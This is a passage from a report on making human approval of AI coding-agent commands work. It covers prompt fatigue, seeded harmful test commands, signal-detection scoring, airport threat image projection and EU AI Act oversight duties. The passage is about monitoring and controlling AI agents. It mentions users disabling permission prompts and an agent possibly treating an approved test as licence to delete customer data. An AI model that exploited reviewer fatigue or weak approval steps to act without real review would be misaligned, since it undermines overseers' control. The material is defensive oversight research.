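The automatic check from the discussion of warnings flags 9 of 10 harmful commands and about 50 of 990 harmless ones. A developer who reviewed only the flagged commands would see about 59 prompts instead of 1,000, but would never see the tenth harmful command. If they caught 13.6% of the harmful commands they saw, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop an average of 1.36 of the ten by reviewing everything and 1.22 by reviewing only the flagged commands. The filter would stop more harmful commands than full review only if it raised the developer's catch rate above 15.1%. That is a small increase, but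 even the 17% that the testers caught early in their sessions is only slightly above the threshold. Besides being fewer, the remaining prompts have to make the danger easier to see.

Some ways of reducing prompts only hide the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" buttons let the agent do more without asking, and that a sandbox helps only if configured correctly. Users who get too many prompts often find their own way to stop them. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, people switched approval off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have run it without permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

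Software that learns from these clicks can make matters worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not preference. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that software propose standing rules based on past decisions. If the developer approved twenty deletions without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would let later deletions run without review too. The software should at least show the earlier actions again and describe what the new rule would cover, at a time when the developer isn't waiting for the agent.

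### Breaks and rotation

The recovery between days in Vance and colleagues' study suggests that rest helps, but only for a while. In the passage Boing Boing quotes, the researchers say the recovery wasn't enough to offset the decline across the week. It came from time without the warnings, so a developer who leaves the agent for an hour to click through other dialogs may benefit less.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, breaks probably have a limited effect. Even if repetition caused the entire fall from 17% to 5% and a break fully reversed it, the developer would still miss five out of six dangerous commands. A pause after every twenty prompts or so may be worth trying in long sessions, but none of these experiments establishes the best interval.

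Rotation means handing the prompts to another person before the first reviewer gets tired. The new reviewer hasn't seen the last fifty prompts, so they have less reason to assume that the next one is harmless. But they don't know what the developer asked for or what the agent has done since. A colleague who takes over halfway through the clean-up might not know that 400 is roughly the right number of deletions. The screen would have to show the saved request and the estimate, and each new reviewer would need time to read them. Rotation therefore suits a team that reviews a steady queue of similar changes, such as payments, better than it suits a developer supervising their own agent.

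### Warnings to be careful, and consequences

Telling people about the dangers doesn't seem to be enough. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because developers who know more about the risks may be more willing to admit that they don't review closely.

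Making reviewers lose money for errors had a clearer effect in the second experiment by Busse and colleagues, with 1,236 people. Some earned a small bonus, up to 50 cents, for each dialog they correctly accepted, and lost all of it if they accepted one from an unknown sender. They made wrong choices 12 to 14 percentage points less often than people with no bonus. This supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error, because a bonus wouldn't change their choices if habituation alone explained them.

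A company would be unwise to copy the experiment's bonus by punishing reviewers for harmful approvals, because the safest response would be to refuse anything unfamiliar. In the experiment, refusing a dialog never cost anyone money they had already earned. The company could instead promptly tell reviewers what happened after they approved a change, including any harm they missed, so that they stop counting harmful approvals as safe.

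## Testing whether the approval step works

Much of the harm that reviewers miss comes to light months later or never, so a company can't measure its catch rate by waiting for complaints. It needs cases where it already knows the right answer, such as seeded tests, in which the company writes the changes itself and knows which ones would do harm if they were real.

### Building the test

The company should write down what counts as harmful before anyone sees results. For the customer table, the definition could be "deletes or alters real data that the request doesn't cover". A rule such as "deletes more than 1,000 rows" would be easier to apply, but it would miss a command that deletes 400 live customer records.

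Each harmful change then needs a harmless twin that looks as similar as possible. The twin of the faulty `DELETE` could be the same command with `AND is_test = true` at the end. Without twins, reviewers might score well by refusing anything long or unfamiliar. For tests of how well people work with AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. For the customer table, a surprising but harmless change could be one that deletes all 8,400 rows after a request to purge every account from before 2025.

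Someone who doesn't know the intended labels should judge the test cases independently to check that the labels are right. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, used an AI model for this. The model judged both versions of each task, shuffled and unlabelled, and agreed with the intended label in 2,221 of 2,400 verdicts. In most disagreements, the model called a harmful version safe. The benchmark had made the harmful versions hard to recognise. Two colleagues could check pairs of database commands in the same way, using the full preview and the request.

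The tests should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers. It spread the errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy contained too many, and kept a fourth copy clean to count false alarms. Reviewers who approve a blatant error, such as a command that empties the customer table, probably aren't reading. If they miss only the subtle errors, the display may be leaving out information they need.

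The approval software should then insert the tests at random points in ordinary work. Asking the agent to propose a harmful command may not work. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now have a program insert the errors after the model replies.

For each test, the software records the decision, the time it took and the number of prompts the reviewer had already seen that day. After some decisions, both approvals and refusals, it should check what the reviewer understood with a question such as "How many live customers would this command have deleted?" A developer who approved the faulty `DELETE` and answers "none" misread its effect. One who answers "8,000" understood the effect but didn't compare it with the request, so a clearer preview wouldn't help. The question has to come after the decision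 because asking it earlier would draw attention to the problem.

The company should repeat the test with new pairs after several weeks of use. A yellow highlight helped people who saw it once but not people who had seen it many times.

### Measures that can't replace the catch rate

Approval rate doesn't show whether the approval step works, because a careful reviewer and one who refuses at random can have the same rate. Time on screen doesn't show it either. In the 80-person study of approval prompts by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the consequence statement decided faster than people who saw the full log and approved slightly fewer harmful requests. A long time may also mean that the reviewer was doing something else. Peh and colleagues record time but don't score it, because someone who passes on the AI's work unread will always be fastest.

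Satisfaction ratings can favor a less effective prompt. Hossain and colleagues' participants rated the workload of the short prompt at 27 on a standard scale, compared with 43 for the consequence statement, but they approved more than twice as many harmful requests with the short prompt. A company that chose the prompt users found least demanding would have picked the worst of the four versions.

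The catch rate is misleading when reported without the rate of wrong refusals. A reviewer who refuses every change has a catch rate of 100%, and a prompt so alarming that reviewers approve nothing leads to the same rate.

### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into more useful measures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. The theory assumes that every change gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that harmful changes give a stronger impression on average. Some safe changes still seem more dangerous than some harmful ones, so the reviewer needs a threshold and refuses any change that seems more dangerous than that.

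The *discrimination score*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless changes. The *response bias*, c, describes where the reviewer puts the threshold:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrong refusal rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones. A positive c means they lean towards approving, and a lower c means they are readier to refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies these measures to AI models that check recommendations, points out that an accuracy score alone can't separate d′ from c.

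With the short prompt, Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 54 of 120 harmful requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). Since z(45.0%) is −0.126 and z(8.3%) is −1.383,

d′ = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26 and c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) ≈ 0.75.

The same calculation for all four versions gives:

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | Wrong refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
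| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Exact action, instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with a consequence statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

As the prompt improved, people got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they also became more willing to refuse. If d′ had risen to 1.77 while the wrong refusal rate stayed at 8.3%, the catch rate would have reached about 65%. So roughly 20 of the 31 percentage points gained came from better discrimination, and the other 11 came from a lower threshold for refusing.

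The fall in the threshold, c, is more certain than the rise in d′. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about zero to 1.1 for the rise in d′ and 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c. The true intervals are wider because each person made 12 of the decisions.

A c of zero isn't always the right target. Under the standard rule that Peh and colleagues give, the reviewer should refuse when the evidence favours harm by a factor of at least

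(share harmless ÷ share harmful) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a miss).

Suppose 1% of changes are harmful, a wrong refusal costs $20 and a miss costs $2,000. There are then 99 harmless changes for every harmful one, and a wrong refusal costs 0.01 times as much as a miss. Multiplying 99 by 0.01 gives about 1, so the best criterion c is close to zero. By that standard, a reviewer with a c of 0.75 approves too readily. If a miss costs much more, as it would with 8,000 customers, the best c is negative.

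#### What pooling hides

Each prompt's score pools the decisions of 20 people, which can lower d′ if their thresholds differ. Suppose two reviewers each have a d′ of 2. One is lenient, catching 50% of harmful changes and wrongly refusing 2% of safe ones, while the other is strict, catching 98% and wrongly refusing 50%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. Part of the apparent gain from the consequence statement could therefore come from people setting more similar thresholds.

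Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but needs many tests. Someone who catches all six harmful changes has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half to the number caught and one to the number of tests, so six out of six becomes 6.5/7, or 93%. With no wrong refusals among six harmless changes, that person's d′ is 2.93. Missing one harmful change lowers it to 2.26, so six changes of each kind are too few to estimate an individual's d′ precisely.

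### How many tests

If reviewers catch 14 of 100 seeded changes, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is roughly 8% to 22%. That is precise enough to show that the approval step works badly, but not to detect a modest improvement. The number of harmful tests needed for each of two designs is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

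| Old design catches | New design catches | Harmful tests per design |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% | About 610 |
| 14% | 24% | About 240 |
| 14% | 28% | About 130 |
| 14% | 50% | About 25 |

The formula assumes that every test goes to a different person. When each person takes several tests, one person's answers tend to be similar, so the number of tests must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers. With ten tests per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 130 tests become about 360.

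A short run of successes also proves little. Five catches out of five are consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%.

When people review very little, collecting enough tests takes a long time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that the company's AI monitors flag each week. If 3% of the reviewed transcripts were tests, reaching 100 tests would take more than a year.

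### Confidence

Reviewers who are unsure can ask a colleague, but those who are confident in a wrong decision won't. To measure how well reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy, the software can have them estimate the probability that each decision was right. The *Brier score* is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

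Suppose a developer makes ten decisions, is 90% confident in each and gets seven right. Each right decision scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.25. Always answering "50%" would give the same score. If the developer had said 70% each time, the average would be 0.21.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the score improved from 0.210 with the short prompt to 0.143 with the consequence statement, but accuracy also rose from 68% to 81%. Someone who always stated their group's accuracy as their confidence would have scored 0.216 with the short prompt and 0.155 with the consequence statement, so nearly all of the improvement could come from better decisions rather than better calibration. A company should also check how confident people were in the harmful changes they approved.

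### Signs from ordinary work

Between tests, a company can count how often people reverse a change soon after approving it. Hospitals do this with the retract-and-reorder measure and with broader ones. In a study that Garrod and colleagues review, 66% of the medication orders that doctors stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, compared with 55% of those stopped within two hours. A longer window includes more errors but also more ordinary changes of plan.

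In another study, the median time between placing a mistaken medication order and cancelling it was about 23 minutes, so a ten-minute window would have missed over half of those cancellations. The reasons clinicians enter also aren't fully reliable. In the three studies that checked, the stated reason was accurate between 48% and 80% of the time.

For the customer table, the company could count restored backups and reverted commands. Like the hospital measures, this count would leave out unnoticed errors. It could also rise if a better display after the deletion helped developers discover their errors sooner. Reversals can provide examples for seeded tests, but they don't measure the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch.

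### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, where the system added false threats to 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the false threats were also more likely to catch the smuggled items, with the odds rising by nearly half for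 each standard deviation increase in their score on the false threats. But screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the smuggled items, so a 90% score on seeded tests doesn't mean a person would catch 90% of real threats.

About 100 tests per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person tested. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average. If tests were seeded at the airport's rate, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would need about seven months of working days to complete that many. A company should therefore use seeded tests to judge the approval step and be very cautious about using them to judge individuals.

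Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They also couldn't calculate d′, because the system didn't separate false alarms from justified searches for things like oversized liquids.

Some false threats look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 such images, with and without the threat. In about one in six, the item looked artificial, for example because it lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Items at an odd angle were easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without these items, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but a seeded database command could be more obviously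 fake, for example if it named a table that doesn't exist.

### Consent, safety and feedback

The screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. The company should also tell developers that it is monitoring them, what it records, and who sees the records, but not which prompts are tests. Knowing about the tests may make developers more careful. This helps while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate may not hold after they end.

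A command planted as a test must be unable to run. The software can show it in place of the agent's real proposal, discard the developer's decision, and then show the real proposal for a separate decision. It should keep the test out of the agent's conversation, because the agent might treat an approved test as permission to do what the command describes, such as deleting customers. If the developer clicks "always allow" on a test, the software must not save that rule.

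Feedback should come immediately after the decision and show the part of the screen that contained the evidence. Reviewers may start to treat every suspicious change as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter false threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no false image was present. If a developer refuses a real command, the system should say that it was not a test and keep the command blocked until somebody has investigated.

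At the airport's rate, 1,000 prompts would include 29 tests. If each test took 33 seconds, the median time with the consequence statement, the reviewer would spend about 16 minutes on them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

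These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

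Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded tests. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management. An agent that tidies a customer table probably wouldn't count as high-risk. For a system that does, a measured catch rate would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training course on automation bias, since developers who knew about problems with agents were no less likely to approve actions without close review.

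### An acceptance test for the customer table

The company could use the following test before relying on its new approval dialog. It needs 12 matched pairs, of which these are four:

| Harmful version | Harmless twin | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Empties the live customer table | Empties the practice table, as requested | Blatant |
| Deletes all 8,400 rows from before 2025 after a request to remove test records | Deletes the same rows after a request to purge all accounts from before 2025 | Clear |
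| Deletes 400 live customers | Deletes 400 test records | Subtle |
| Deletes the test records and 60 real invoices linked to them | Deletes the test records only | Subtle |

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| People | 20 developers who know that some prompts are tests |
| Material | One version from each pair per developer, 6 harmful and 6 harmless, scattered among ordinary prompts |
| Catch rate | Developers refuse at least 108 of 120 harmful changes (90%) |
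| Wrong refusal rate | Developers refuse no more than 6 of 120 harmless changes (5%) |
| Understanding | Developers correctly state the number of live customers affected in at least 90% of the decisions where the software asks |
| Confidence | The company records the Brier score and the confidence behind each missed change |
| Safety | No seeded command reaches the database, and every real command gets its own decision |
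| Repeat | The company runs the test again after eight weeks, with new pairs and the same pass marks |

A result exactly on both pass marks corresponds to a d′ of 2.9, well above the 1.77 in Hossain and colleagues' study. The company should set the pass mark for catches, here 90%, according to how much harm a missed deletion would do. Catching 108 out of 120 would put the true catch rate between about 80% and 95% if each person's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with one another.

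If tests make up 3% of prompts, running 12 tests takes 400 prompts, or eight days at 50 prompts a day. A dialog that appears only for risky deletions will come up far less often, so the company may have to run the test in a special session on a copy of the database. People will probably be more alert there than at work, so a pass is weaker evidence that the approval step works.

A company with five developers would get only 30 harmful tests. If the developers caught 27, the true catch rate could be from about 74% to 97%, even if their answers were independent. Thirty tests are too few to distinguish a good dialog from a very good one, but enough to identify a prompt with which developers catch only one harmful command in seven.
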